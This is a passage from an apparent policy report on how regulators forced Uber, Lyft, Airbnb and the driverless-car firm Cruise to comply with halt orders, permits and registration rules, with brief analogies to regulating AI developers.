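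Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 29 May 2017. More than two-thirds of each chamber had voted for it, so it could take effect immediately, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day after just over a year away. According to the Texas Tribune, the law required annual criminal background checks and a state permit costing $5,000 a year, but no fingerprints.

Uber and Lyft also spent less on changing state law than on Proposition 1, the city vote they lost. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two companies together spent between about $1.2 million and $2.3 million on lobbying in Texas in the first half of 2017. The figure is a range because the disclosures give lobbying costs only in ranges, but even the top of it is less than a quarter of what the companies spent on Proposition 1.

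### Preemption in other states

Texas was late in limiting its cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. By January 2018, according to Borkholder and colleagues, 41 states had passed laws that removed some or all of cities' power to set their own standards for the service. That count includes laws that limited cities only by implication. The report comes from two groups that campaign for workers' rights, and it is openly hostile to the companies. But its account of how the laws came about is based on emails, lobbying records and interviews from several states, and much of it is specific enough to check.

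Researchers describe a recurring sequence. A ride-hailing company launched in a city, sometimes illegally, and quickly built a base of passengers and drivers. When the city tried to regulate it, the company threatened to leave, or left, and asked the state to resolve the resulting crisis. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. Emails show that Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio. In Florida, a senator's staff sent Uber a draft that they called "our Uber language".

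Fines did little to stop Uber from operating illegally in Pennsylvania. The state's utility commission sought $11.3 million from the company for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million in 2017. In Philadelphia, where a separate agency was impounding cars, Uber promised to pay its drivers' fines and impoundment costs. Ten months later it was still operating there illegally, with more than 12,000 drivers.

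There is a reasonable case for statewide rules, since a driver may cross several city boundaries in a day. The Office of the Texas Governor criticized the "patchwork" of local regulation in *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017). A state could meet that objection by setting a minimum standard and letting cities add to it, or by adopting the strictest city's rules for everyone. Texas instead removed the requirement that Austin's voters had just chosen to keep.

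A city's halt order may last only as long as the state allows it. Congress could likewise override a state's order, and some AI companies have asked it to override state AI laws.

### Seventy-five days in California

California had regulated ride-hailing at state level since 2013, so Uber and Lyft had no friendlier state government to appeal to and took their dispute over employment to the voters. AB 5, a state law in force from January 2020, treated workers as employees unless the hiring company could meet three conditions, one of which was that the worker did something outside the company's usual business. Uber and Lyft classified their drivers as independent contractors, who do not get the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance that employees get. They argued, as Uber had since 2010, that they only connected drivers with customers.

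California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order On People's Mot. for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions*. On 10 August, Judge Ethan Schulman ordered the companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors while the case continued. He found that driving passengers was plainly part of the companies' usual business. He delayed the order for ten days, according to *California Court Says Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Employees Not Contractors*.

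The injunction required the companies to change the terms on which they offered rides, not to stop offering them. Both responded that they would suspend service throughout the state, as described in *Oh, We Were Just Leaving!* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. A shutdown would have been over-compliance, since they could in principle have hired their drivers as employees. It is unclear whether they could have done so in ten days, because reclassifying hundreds of thousands of people takes time, but they had known about AB 5 for almost a year.

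In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders a party to do something, but generally not one that only forbids something. Uber (2020) sought a stay by arguing that Schulman's order was of the first kind because it would "drastically" change the status quo. The state could reply that the order merely forbade an illegal practice. On 20 August, with the shutdown due that night, an appeals court granted a stay and the service continued.

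In October the California Court of Appeal upheld the injunction against the companies in *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, but left the stay in place for at least 60 days after it formally returned the case to the trial court. The election was on 3 November, 75 days after the court first granted the stay.

Proposition 22, on that day's ballot, declared app-based drivers to be independent contractors if the companies met certain conditions. It offered drivers some benefits, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting for one. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates spent just over $200 million on the campaign, making it the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history at that point. Opponents, mostly trade unions, spent about $20 million. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote. It required a seven-eighths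 majority in each house of the legislature for most amendments, which made it almost impossible for lawmakers to change.

Drivers and a trade union challenged Proposition 22. A trial judge ruled it unconstitutional in August 2021, an appeals court largely reversed that ruling in March 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California* on 25 July 2024. The court decided a fairly narrow question, whether the measure conflicted with the legislature's constitutional power over compensation for injured workers. Proposition 22 remained in force throughout the challenge, so delay helped the companies, as it had when they faced the injunction.

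Spending alone doesn't explain why the companies won the vote in California but lost in Austin. They outspent the main opposition group by about 80 to one in Austin and closer to ten to one in California. Austin's voters were deciding on a safety check for drivers, in a local election that the companies' advertising had turned into a test of who ran the city. Californians had just come within hours of losing the service, and the campaign told them that drivers wanted to stay independent. Either difference might account for the result.

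### Why users and delay matter

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry's law review article *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) named the practice of building a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. It uses examples including Uber, Airbnb and Tesla to describe a common strategy, in which a company enters a market where the law is unclear, tries to become too big to ban before regulators react, and mobilises its users if they do. In ordinary lobbying, by contrast, a company usually asks for a change in the law before building a business that depends on it.

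In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), Ruth Berins Collier, Veena Dubal and Christopher Carter studied who gained from the strategy in disputes over Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts. They found that Uber first disregarded the existing taxi rules, then largely won the political fights over writing separate rules for itself. Passengers and drivers turned out in large numbers, but they had little power of their own and depended on Uber or its opponents to represent them. Passengers got the service they wanted, while drivers gained less and their complaints about employment ended up in court, as they later did in California.

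Uber's campaign in Miami-Dade County shows how easily a company can mobilise its users. According to Borkholder and colleagues, Uber emailed every rider in the area in January 2016 under the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade", with a link for writing to their county commissioner. Neither of the plans before the commission would have banned Uber. The commission's chair, Jean Monestime, was backing rules that would have treated taxis and ride-hailing more alike. He received a copy of every message they sent and withdrew his proposal.

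In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen treated this tie to consumers as a distinct source of political power. People who rely on a platform every day tend to side with it when a government threatens it, often without being asked. Culpepper and Thelen also argued that this support weakens when an issue makes people think as citizens, as privacy scandals can. Austin fits that argument rather well. Laura Morrison, a former council member who campaigned against Proposition 1, took the result to mean "that's not how we do democracy in this city".

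*Stalling the State* (2023), by Joanna Mazur and Marcin Serafin, examines how platforms contribute to delays and profit from them. Mazur and Serafin distinguish delay in enforcing existing rules from delay in adopting new ones. Both kinds occurred in California, where the stay postponed enforcement until the companies could replace the law, and every month of ordinary service gave passengers another reason to vote to keep it.

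These are mostly case studies of companies that became large and famous, so they are better evidence of how the strategy works than of how often it succeeds. Scholars would rarely study a start-up that a regulator closed in its first month.

### Where the platforms lost

In *Regulating Uber* (2018), Thelen compared Uber's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. In Germany, taxi associations were organised well enough to fight Uber nationally. Public authorities and many consumers agreed with them that the existing rules protected the public, so Uber could not present itself as defending passengers against a local cartel. Sweden had already deregulated its taxis, and the argument there was largely about whether drivers paid their taxes. The firm and the app were much the same in all three countries, so Thelen attributed the different outcomes to the opponents and institutions Uber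 faced.

In 2015 Uber defeated New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to limit the number of ride-hailing cars, partly by adding an app feature that showed the long waits it predicted under the plan. But in August 2018 the city council froze new vehicle licences and authorised minimum pay for drivers. By then traffic had worsened and several drivers in financial distress had killed themselves. Many drivers wanted the limit, which made it harder for Uber to speak for them. The freeze also left every existing car on the road, so passengers had less to lose than they would from a ban.

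In 2016 Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to block internet access to unlicensed ride-hailing services. This meant Uber could not keep operating without a licence, and it suspended operations there that July.

Elsewhere the firms lost in the highest courts. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts kept a measure resembling Proposition 22 off the ballot because it combined unrelated subjects, which the state's constitution forbids. In Britain, Uber fought for years against a tribunal ruling that its drivers were "workers", a category with some but not all of the rights of employees. The UK Supreme Court ruled against it unanimously in *Uber BV v Aslam* in February 2021. Uber could not appeal to a higher British court or propose a ballot measure. The following month, it announced that more than 70,000 UK drivers would receive holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage,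 though it counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger as working time.

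## Making home-sharing platforms answerable for illegal listings

Airbnb runs a website where people, known as hosts, rent out their homes or spare rooms to travellers, and it takes a fee from each booking. Many cities restrict short-term rentals, usually meaning stays of less than 30 days, because they take homes off the ordinary housing market. Like Uber, Airbnb said it was only an intermediary, and its claim was stronger than Uber's because its hosts supply the homes, write the listings and set the prices. The early laws therefore penalised hosts, and illegal rentals continued on a large scale. The number fell sharply only after the authorities made Airbnb responsible for checking that a rental was legal.

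### Why fining hosts failed

In 2010 New York State banned renting out most apartments for less than 30 days unless a permanent resident was there during the stay. Airbnb had fought the law and did not change its listing policies when the law took effect in 2011, according to Skift, a travel industry news site. The fines applied to hosts, so the company risked little. In 2014 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that nearly 72% of Airbnb's listings in New York City were illegal. Fortune (2014) reported that bookings in the city since the start of 2010 had totaled about $304 million, of which Airbnb received almost $40 million.

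Inspectors had trouble finding the apartments because Airbnb's public listings left out the host's full name and the exact address, which the company kept in its own records. In 2016 alone, Airbnb handled more than 700,000 bookings in New York. The federal judge Paul Engelmayer (2019) noted in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* that the city had sent Airbnb just ten subpoenas, each about a single building or a group of related ones. Airbnb objected to many of them, so the city had to go to court or negotiate.

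Landlord v. Tenant's *Court Upholds NYC Rules for Registration of Short-Term Apartment Rentals* reports that New York City issued over 15,000 violations for illegal short-term rentals between 2017 and 2021, and that the city estimated there were 43,000 illegal listings in 2018 alone. That is about 3,000 violations a year, or one for every 14 illegal listings. With so few violations issued, many hosts could treat a fine as a business expense.

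San Francisco legalised short-term rentals in February 2015 but required hosts to register with the city in person. By May 2017 only 2,100 hosts had registered, while Airbnb alone had more than 8,000 listings there, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017). Unregistered hosts could still advertise on Airbnb and get paid through it, so they had little reason to register.

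### Registration, booking checks and data

Cities eventually combined registration with two duties for the platforms. The city issues a host a registration number after confirming that the rental is legal, for example by checking that the host lives there. The platform must verify the number before it processes a booking, and the city can fine it for failing to do so. Officials then have to watch a few companies instead of tracking down thousands of apartments. The platform must also send the city records of its listings or bookings, which officials can use to find hosts who misuse a number and platforms that skip the check.

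A licence number is of little use if nobody checks it. Philadelphia requires hosts to have licences, but 1,327 of the 3,734 Airbnb listings examined by the City Controller had inactive, expired or ineligible ones in June 2026, according to *City Controller Finds One-Third of Short-Term Rentals Cannot Be Matched* (2026).

### San Francisco's settlement

In 2016 San Francisco amended its law so that a platform could be fined up to $1,000 for each illegal booking on which it earned a fee, far more than a platform earns from most bookings. Airbnb and a rival, HomeAway, sued on 27 June 2016. That November, Judge James Donato rejected their three main arguments. He left open one practical objection, that the city had no quick way to tell a platform whether a home was registered, and told the two sides to keep working on a solution.

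Airbnb and HomeAway settled with San Francisco on 1 May 2017. They agreed to require a registration number, or proof of a pending application, before a host could post a listing. They would also send the city a monthly list of their listings there and cancel future stays at any home whose registration the city found invalid. In return, hosts could apply through the companies' websites, which addressed much of Donato's concern. New hosts had to comply within 120 days and everyone else within 240.

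Airbnb also had a commercial reason to settle. The lawsuit could have hampered its plans to expand and sell shares to the public, according to a New York Times article that the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *Airbnb settles lawsuit* (2017). Investors prefer a company whose main business is clearly legal, so a firm planning to go public may be easier to discipline than a young start-up.

Brasuell (2018) reported in *Airbnb Sheds Thousands of Hosts in San Francisco* that thousands of hosts stopped renting to tourists around the final deadline of 16 January 2018. Under the settlement, Airbnb and HomeAway removed the listings that remained unregistered. This result came almost three years after the city legalised short-term rentals, but only 19 months after the companies sued.

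### Santa Monica and platform immunity

Airbnb and HomeAway's main legal defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so the site is generally not liable for it. The companies argued that a city therefore could not make them police listings written by hosts.

Santa Monica, a small coastal city next to Los Angeles, passed its first ordinance in May 2015, forbidding platforms to advertise unauthorised rentals. After the companies sued, the city rewrote the law in January 2017 to regulate bookings instead. Platforms could no longer complete a booking for a property that was not on the city's register. They also had to collect taxes, report listings and bookings, and refuse fees for services connected with illegal rentals. Violations could bring a fine of up to $500,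 six months in jail, or both.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the revised law in March 2019. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2019) reasoned that a platform could obey by checking each booking request against the register, without reviewing or removing any host's listing. The companies objected that nobody would run a website listing homes that customers could not book, so in practice they would have to take the listings down. Nguyen accepted that they would remove the listings, but treated this as a business choice that the law did not require. She wrote that accepting their argument for immunity would risk exempting internet companies from most local regulation.

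The distinction is fairly slight, because the same listings disappear either way. Eric Goldman (2019), in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, criticised the opinion's "overexpansive language" but did not find its outcome novel. The ruling was still very useful to regulators, because a city in the Ninth Circuit could now avoid the strongest objection to platform liability by writing its law to regulate transactions.

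The court reaffirmed its decision in August 2019, and Airbnb settled that December. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Settlement with Airbnb Guarantees Compliance with Home-Sharing Ordinance* (2019), Airbnb agreed to require a licence number for every listing and limit each host to one home. It also agreed to remove listings that broke that limit after 20 January 2020, report regularly to the city and pay it $2 for every night booked. Airbnb had only about 1,400 listings in Santa Monica in early 2018, so it probably fought for so long because other cities could copy the law.

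An AI developer would struggle to present itself as an intermediary for a model it trained and runs. A cloud company that resells the model could make that argument more plausibly.

### New York's blocked data law

New York City first sought the data through a law, signed in August 2018, that would have required platforms to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name, address, phone number and rental income. For each listing a platform failed to report properly, it could owe $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater. Engelmayer calculated that, under the city's initial reading of the law, Airbnb would have owed more than $1 billion if the law had applied in 2016 and Airbnb had ignored it. The city later adopted a narrower reading.

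Airbnb and HomeAway sued before the law took effect, and Engelmayer blocked it on 3 January 2019 while the case continued. He held that compulsory reporting on this scale was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Targeted subpoenas were different because a company could challenge them before handing over any data, whereas the new law required data about every host, including those the city did not suspect of anything.

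Airbnb gained time from this ruling, but its legal argument was sound, so its lawsuit should not count simply as stalling. The ruling still had considerable financial value to the company, because the blocked rule had threatened to halve its bookings in the city, according to Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019).

The city later accepted less data from platforms, which now report quarterly and only on listings that seem to offer an entire home or space for three or more guests, the kinds most likely to be illegal. Airbnb said in a 2023 court filing that an earlier law, in force since 2021, had led 29,000 hosts to leave the city's short-term market, according to a Reuters report by Oladipo. If that law is the revised reporting rule, as the date suggests, many hosts left once they expected the city to see their records.

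### Local Law 18

In 2022 New York City adopted Local Law 18, which requires hosts to register and platforms to verify each registration electronically before processing a booking. Landlords can also add their buildings to a list of places where the city will not register short-term rentals. The law kept the old requirements that a host live in the home, be present during the stay and take no more than two guests.

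Airbnb and three hosts sued New York City in June 2023, and Judge Arlene Bluth dismissed both cases on 8 August. Insurance Journal reported that she called the restrictions "entirely rational" and said registration would help catch illegal rentals before they appeared on Airbnb. In the hosts' case, *Arora v New York City Mayor's Off. of Special Enforcement* (2023), she found that none of the three had applied to register, so they had caused any loss themselves. The city began enforcing the law on 5 September.

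Short-term Airbnb listings fell by 83% within a year, to 3,700, according to data from the firm AirDNA reported by Fortune (2024). This implies that there were about 22,000 at the start. Airbnb has put the fall at about 92%. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18* gives larger numbers, with an estimated 60,000 illegal listings on the major platforms in 2018 and over 38,000 active listings on a single site in early 2023. The estimates vary because they cover different dates, platforms and kinds of listing. They also don't show how many homes returned to ordinary tenants, since a host could keep a listing by switching it to stays of 30 days or more.

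New York City had more than 3,500 registered hosts by September 2026, according to the Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*.

### How hosts evade the checks

Some hosts register a legal rental and then change the listing. In 2025 the city found that about 20% of registered listings had gone back to illegal use, such as offering the entire home, and it warned about 500 hosts. A partial review in 2026 found 27%, according to Skift's *NYC Finds 27% of Approved Short-Term Rental Listings Are Now Illegal*. The two reviews may not be comparable, so the apparent increase may not be real. If the true share is about a quarter, some 900 of the 3,500 registered hosts are breaking the rules, far fewer than before the law.

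*New York City Sues Landlord*, from the New York City Office of Special Enforcement, describes a lawsuit the city filed in April 2026 against a landlord and his associates. They allegedly used fraudulent documents to get six registrations, then altered the listings to offer whole apartments or take larger groups. The city says about 1,400 illegal rentals brought in more than $1.3 million.

Airbnb had verified registrations as the law required. In Skift's *NYC Sues Landlord Over Illegal Short-Term Rentals*, Christian Klossner, who heads New York City's enforcement office, said the company could also stop hosts from turning legal listings into illegal ones, but that "nothing in existing law requires it do so". A frontier developer could comply just as narrowly with a regulator's order to check customers' identities at sign-up, carrying out the checks faithfully but ignoring what customers did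 with the model afterwards.

Other hosts leave the large platforms. One Manhattan landlord built his own booking website after Airbnb began checking registrations, and ignored a cease-and-desist letter in November 2024, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Files Multi-Million-Dollar Lawsuit to Hold Landlord Accountable*. His tenants said he had removed the buzzer and intercom from one building to keep inspectors out. The city alleges he hosted more than 900 guests and collected over $550,000 from February 2023. Kiki Club, a small platform, failed to verify and report nearly 400 rentals and settled for $152,000. The city still had to pursue individual offenders, but platform liability left far fewer of them.

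### Was it a ban, and did it lower rents?

Airbnb called Local Law 18 a "de facto ban" and said it would eliminate 95% of the company's $85 million annual revenue in the city, according to Gothamist's *Judge tosses Airbnb's attempt to block NYC's strict new rental rules*. The West Side Spirit's *Judge To Airbnb* (2023) reported that Bluth dismissed the 95% figure as "entirely speculative". Airbnb's forecast now looks fairly accurate, if revenue fell about as much as listings did. Klossner's office replies that the law "simply prevents rentals that were already illegal". The forecast and the office's reply can both be true if Airbnb earned most of its revenue in the city from illegal rentals.

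Airbnb had a stronger complaint about the registration process. Only 29 homes had registered by 3 May 2023, according to The Real Deal (2023), and hosts were still complaining of a backlog days before enforcement began. In the year to mid-2025, the city approved 40% of applications, and by the end of that period the average review time had fallen to less than a week.

Airbnb also argues that the law failed to meet its own goals. In *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*, the company points out that vacancy rates have not changed, rents have kept rising, and visitors pay more for hotels and spend less outside Manhattan. *Special interests vs. the public interest* (2025), a report for Airbnb by the economists Salinger, Latham and colleagues, makes a similar case about hotel prices. The company blames the hotel industry, which has lobbied for the restrictions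 and benefits from less competition.

Rising rents are weak evidence that the law had no effect, since they might have risen faster without it. Any effect was also likely to be small. The city estimates that illegal rentals occupied at most 18,000 homes in 2018, while an opinion article in City Limits that criticises the law puts the city's housing shortage at 227,000. Returning all of those homes to tenants would have covered only about 8% of the shortage. Supporters of the law worry more about relaxing it. In *Homes, Not Hotels*, Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) argue that allowing rentals without a host present would raise the price of small houses and push up rents. This evidence doesn't settle whether the law was good housing policy, but a halt order can stop an activity without producing the wider benefit its authors promised.

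### Spain's removal order

Spain targeted the advertisements directly. In October 2024 its consumer ministry reported that Airbnb was carrying more than 65,000 illegal listings. The company did not act, and two months later the ministry opened proceedings against it, according to Ara, a Catalan newspaper. Some listings had no licence number and others had a false one. Many omitted whether the landlord was a business or a private individual, which affects a customer's legal rights.

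In May 2025 Spain's government announced an order to block 65,935 listings, 5,800 of them immediately. Airbnb appealed, but a court left the order in place on 19 June, according to AP News' *Spanish court rejects Airbnb appeal* (2025). Airbnb removed about 65,000 listings in July. The High Court of Madrid later rejected a separate appeal covering 34,728 of the listings, according to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs' *The courts uphold, for the second time, the actions taken*.

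In December 2025 the ministry fined Airbnb €64,055,311, or nearly €1,000 per listing. It set the fine at six times the company's illegal profit, which implies a profit of about €10.7 million. SpaceDaily reported that the ministry counted profits from when it warned Airbnb until the listings came down, but Ara reported that the count began when the listings first appeared. Airbnb called the ministry's actions "contrary to applicable regulations in Spain" and said that more than 70,000 listings had added registration numbers during 2025. In March 2026 the Madrid court refused to suspend the fine, so Airbnb has to pay while its challenge continues, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain hits Airbnb with €64m fine* (2026).

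ShortTermRentalz reported that Barcelona intends to go further and phase out tourist apartments by 2028. The plan gives hosts some reason to fear that registration leads to prohibition. Once every legal rental needs a licence and platforms refuse homes without one, a city can close the whole market by ending the licences.

### How long obedience took and what the delay was worth

| Place | First rule or warning | Duty placed on Airbnb | Airbnb blocked or removed listings | Total time |
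|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2015 | 2016 | By January 2018 | About 3 years |
| Santa Monica | May 2015 | May 2015, rewritten January 2017 | From January 2020 | 4 years 8 months |
| New York City | 2011 | 2022 | From September 2023 | About 12 years |
| Spain | October 2024 | May 2025 | July 2025 | 9 months |

Airbnb complied in all four places once it had lost in court or settled. Most of the twelve years in New York passed before the city required platforms to check registrations, so the delay had more to do with badly aimed law than with defiance. Compliance was also fairly easy technically, because every booking already passed through Airbnb's computers. Illegal listings would have been difficult to hide from officials, since customers had to be able to see them.

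Delay was valuable to Airbnb, which projected that Local Law 18 would cost it $6.7 million in net revenue a month, The Real Deal reported. Airbnb had reason to quote a high figure because it was asking a judge for relief, but even half that amount would pay for a lot of litigation. Still, New York provided only about 1% of Airbnb's revenue, according to Fortune (2023), so the company could afford to lose the city's business. Obeying an order against a firm's main product everywhere would cost far more. If Spain's fine survives the challenge, delay there will have cost more than it earned.

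Airbnb has continued to check registrations in New York while trying to get the rules relaxed. It asked the city to relax them a year after enforcement began, and a bill it supported to loosen them failed in late 2025, according to AltexSoft's *NYC Sues Over Alleged $1.3M Airbnb Bait and Switch*.

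## Permits that can be withdrawn from driverless-car firms

Uber and Airbnb opened for business before dealing with regulators, but a company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it sends out its first car. The permit requirement changes who has to act when the company and the regulator disagree. After Uber ignored officials' first letters in 2010, they had to fine it, sue it or catch its drivers. If the DMV suspends a driverless-car permit, the firm breaks the law as soon as it sends out another car, and the firm, not the DMV, has to ask for a hearing.

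The procedure also favours the authority. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave the robotaxi company Cruise five days to ask for a hearing and the department up to 21 more days to hold one, and the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. London's licensing law, by contrast, let Uber keep operating through two appeals. California police could also impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended permit. Robotaxis are easy to spot, and impounding one hurts the company directly, whereas French police who seized cars over UberPop took them from drivers.

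### Two agencies, two permissions

California legalised the testing of self-driving cars in 2012. The Department of Motor Vehicles issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014, and rules for testing without one and for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public, in 2018. Each of these three activities requires a separate permit. Thirty-six companies held a permit to test with a driver in June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Only six had ever received a permit to test without a driver, and three a permit to deploy without one.

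A firm that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the CPUC, the state utilities commission that fined Uber in 2012. On 10 August 2023, CPUC (2023) announced that Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) describes the DMV's and the CPUC's powers as overlapping. The city had no permit to withhold, so it could only ask the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand.

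Either the DMV or the CPUC can therefore stop a paid driverless service, and a firm approved by one may still be waiting for the other. CBS News reported that Waymo planned to open in San Diego in mid-2026 after the DMV had approved a larger operating area, but still needed the CPUC's consent. Waymo sought CPUC approval that summer for a new passenger safety plan to go with a DMV-approved expansion, according to a letter from the agency (CPUC, 2026).

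### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began a trial of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without applying for a testing permit. Each car had an employee ready to take over. The DMV wrote to Uber the same day ordering it to stop, but Uber refused (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). Uber argued that the rules covered only fully autonomous vehicles and that its cars did not meet the state's definition because they always had a safety driver (Fortune, 2016).

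Uber's argument that it didn't need a permit because its cars had drivers was poor. The only permit California offered in 2016 was for testing with a driver, so having a driver could hardly exempt a company from the requirement. Uber's reading would also have exempted most of the firms that had already applied for permits.

The permit cost $150, according to *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, a statement by Consumer Watchdog, which campaigned against the trial. The DMV said it could issue one within 72 hours of receiving a complete application. Uber may have wanted to avoid the reports that permit holders had to file about their tests, since it evidently wasn't trying to save money or time. The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) noted that if Uber got a permit in the new year, it would not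 have to report any of its 2016 data.

Two days into Uber's 2016 self-driving trial in San Francisco, the state attorney general's office threatened to seek an injunction, but Uber kept the cars on the road. On 21 December the California DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the paperwork did not mark the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber ended the trial that day, after meeting with the DMV and the attorney general's office, according to *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (Auto Rental News, 2016). KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, could not establish whether Uber stopped before or after the revocation.

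Revoking the registrations avoided the argument over definitions. Lawyers could dispute whether a Volvo with a safety driver was an autonomous vehicle, but any car needs a registration to use a public road. To get an injunction, the attorney general would first have had to persuade a judge that Uber had misread the rules. The state already had the power to revoke registrations, and the revocation took effect in a day.

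Uber loaded the cars onto trucks for Arizona the next morning. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms". Fortune noted that Uber already had operations there and might have been planning the move anyway. In March 2017 Uber got the California permit after all and resumed testing in San Francisco.

### The death in Tempe

Arizona did not require a special permit to test a self-driving car with someone at the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos was driving itself through Tempe when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The employee in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone.

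Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day. Ducey suspended the company's right to test in Arizona on 26 March, eight days after the crash. Uber had already parked its cars, so the effect of his order was that Uber could no longer decide for itself when to start again. The company closed its Arizona programme that May. It also let its California permit lapse.

Federal investigators later blamed the crash mainly on the distracted employee. They listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. A permit requirement might not have saved Herzberg, since California had given Uber a permit by then and the cars in both states were much the same. But moving to Arizona let Uber test for 15 months with very little supervision, and the governor who had invited the company intervened only after Herzberg's death.

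### What Cruise showed officials

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a driverless-car firm majority-owned by General Motors, charge fares around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at the time allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV considered that too drastic and got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

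On 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

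Cruise's leaders and more than 100 other employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The company briefed several agencies that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and wait for questions. The agencies ended up with very different information.

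| Agency | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Watched the full video several times and asked about the dragging | 3 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play that part | 3 October, after the meeting |
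| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed: the full video with connection problems (Cruise), or a video that ended at the first stop (DMV) | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; Cruise said it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst denied it | 19 October |

The city departments, which had no power over Cruise's permits, were the best informed. The DMV found out about the dragging from another government agency.

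Cruise spokeswoman Hannah Lindow maintained that the company had shown the DMV the complete video "multiple times" (CalMatters, 2023). The Highway Patrol, whose officers were also at the meeting, backed the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, could not determine from its forensic review which video Cruise had played. It concluded that staff had probably tried to show the full one and found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but all 88 were current or former Cruise employees and contractors. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

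In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. The written report behind the charge, filed on the afternoon after the crash, left out the dragging. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video that day, which makes a careful plan to deceive unlikely. But it did not correct the report, and its next one, ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging.

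### The suspension of 24 October

Cruise's lobbyists heard on 23 October that a suspension might be coming. The next morning the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, to make what he later called a "Hail Mary" appeal, while a colleague phoned another official "to beg for 1 day of discussions". The DMV emailed Cruise the order at 10:28 a.m. and announced it publicly at the same time.

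The California DMV said it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a companion order, it suspended the company's permit for driverless testing (California DMV, 2023). The suspension had "no set time" and would last until Cruise had corrected the problems, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers.

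The same day, Cruise announced that it was pausing its driverless cars in San Francisco, InsideEVs reported. Vogt published a blog post saying that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, which the CPUC later called misleading. Cruise publicly disputed the DMV's account but obeyed its order immediately.

Cruise then went further than the order required, telling NHTSA on 27 October that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets, including Arizona and Texas, where the DMV has no authority. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Vogt resigned that month. By January, 11 employees connected with the briefings had left, and the company had announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce.

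The fines came much later:

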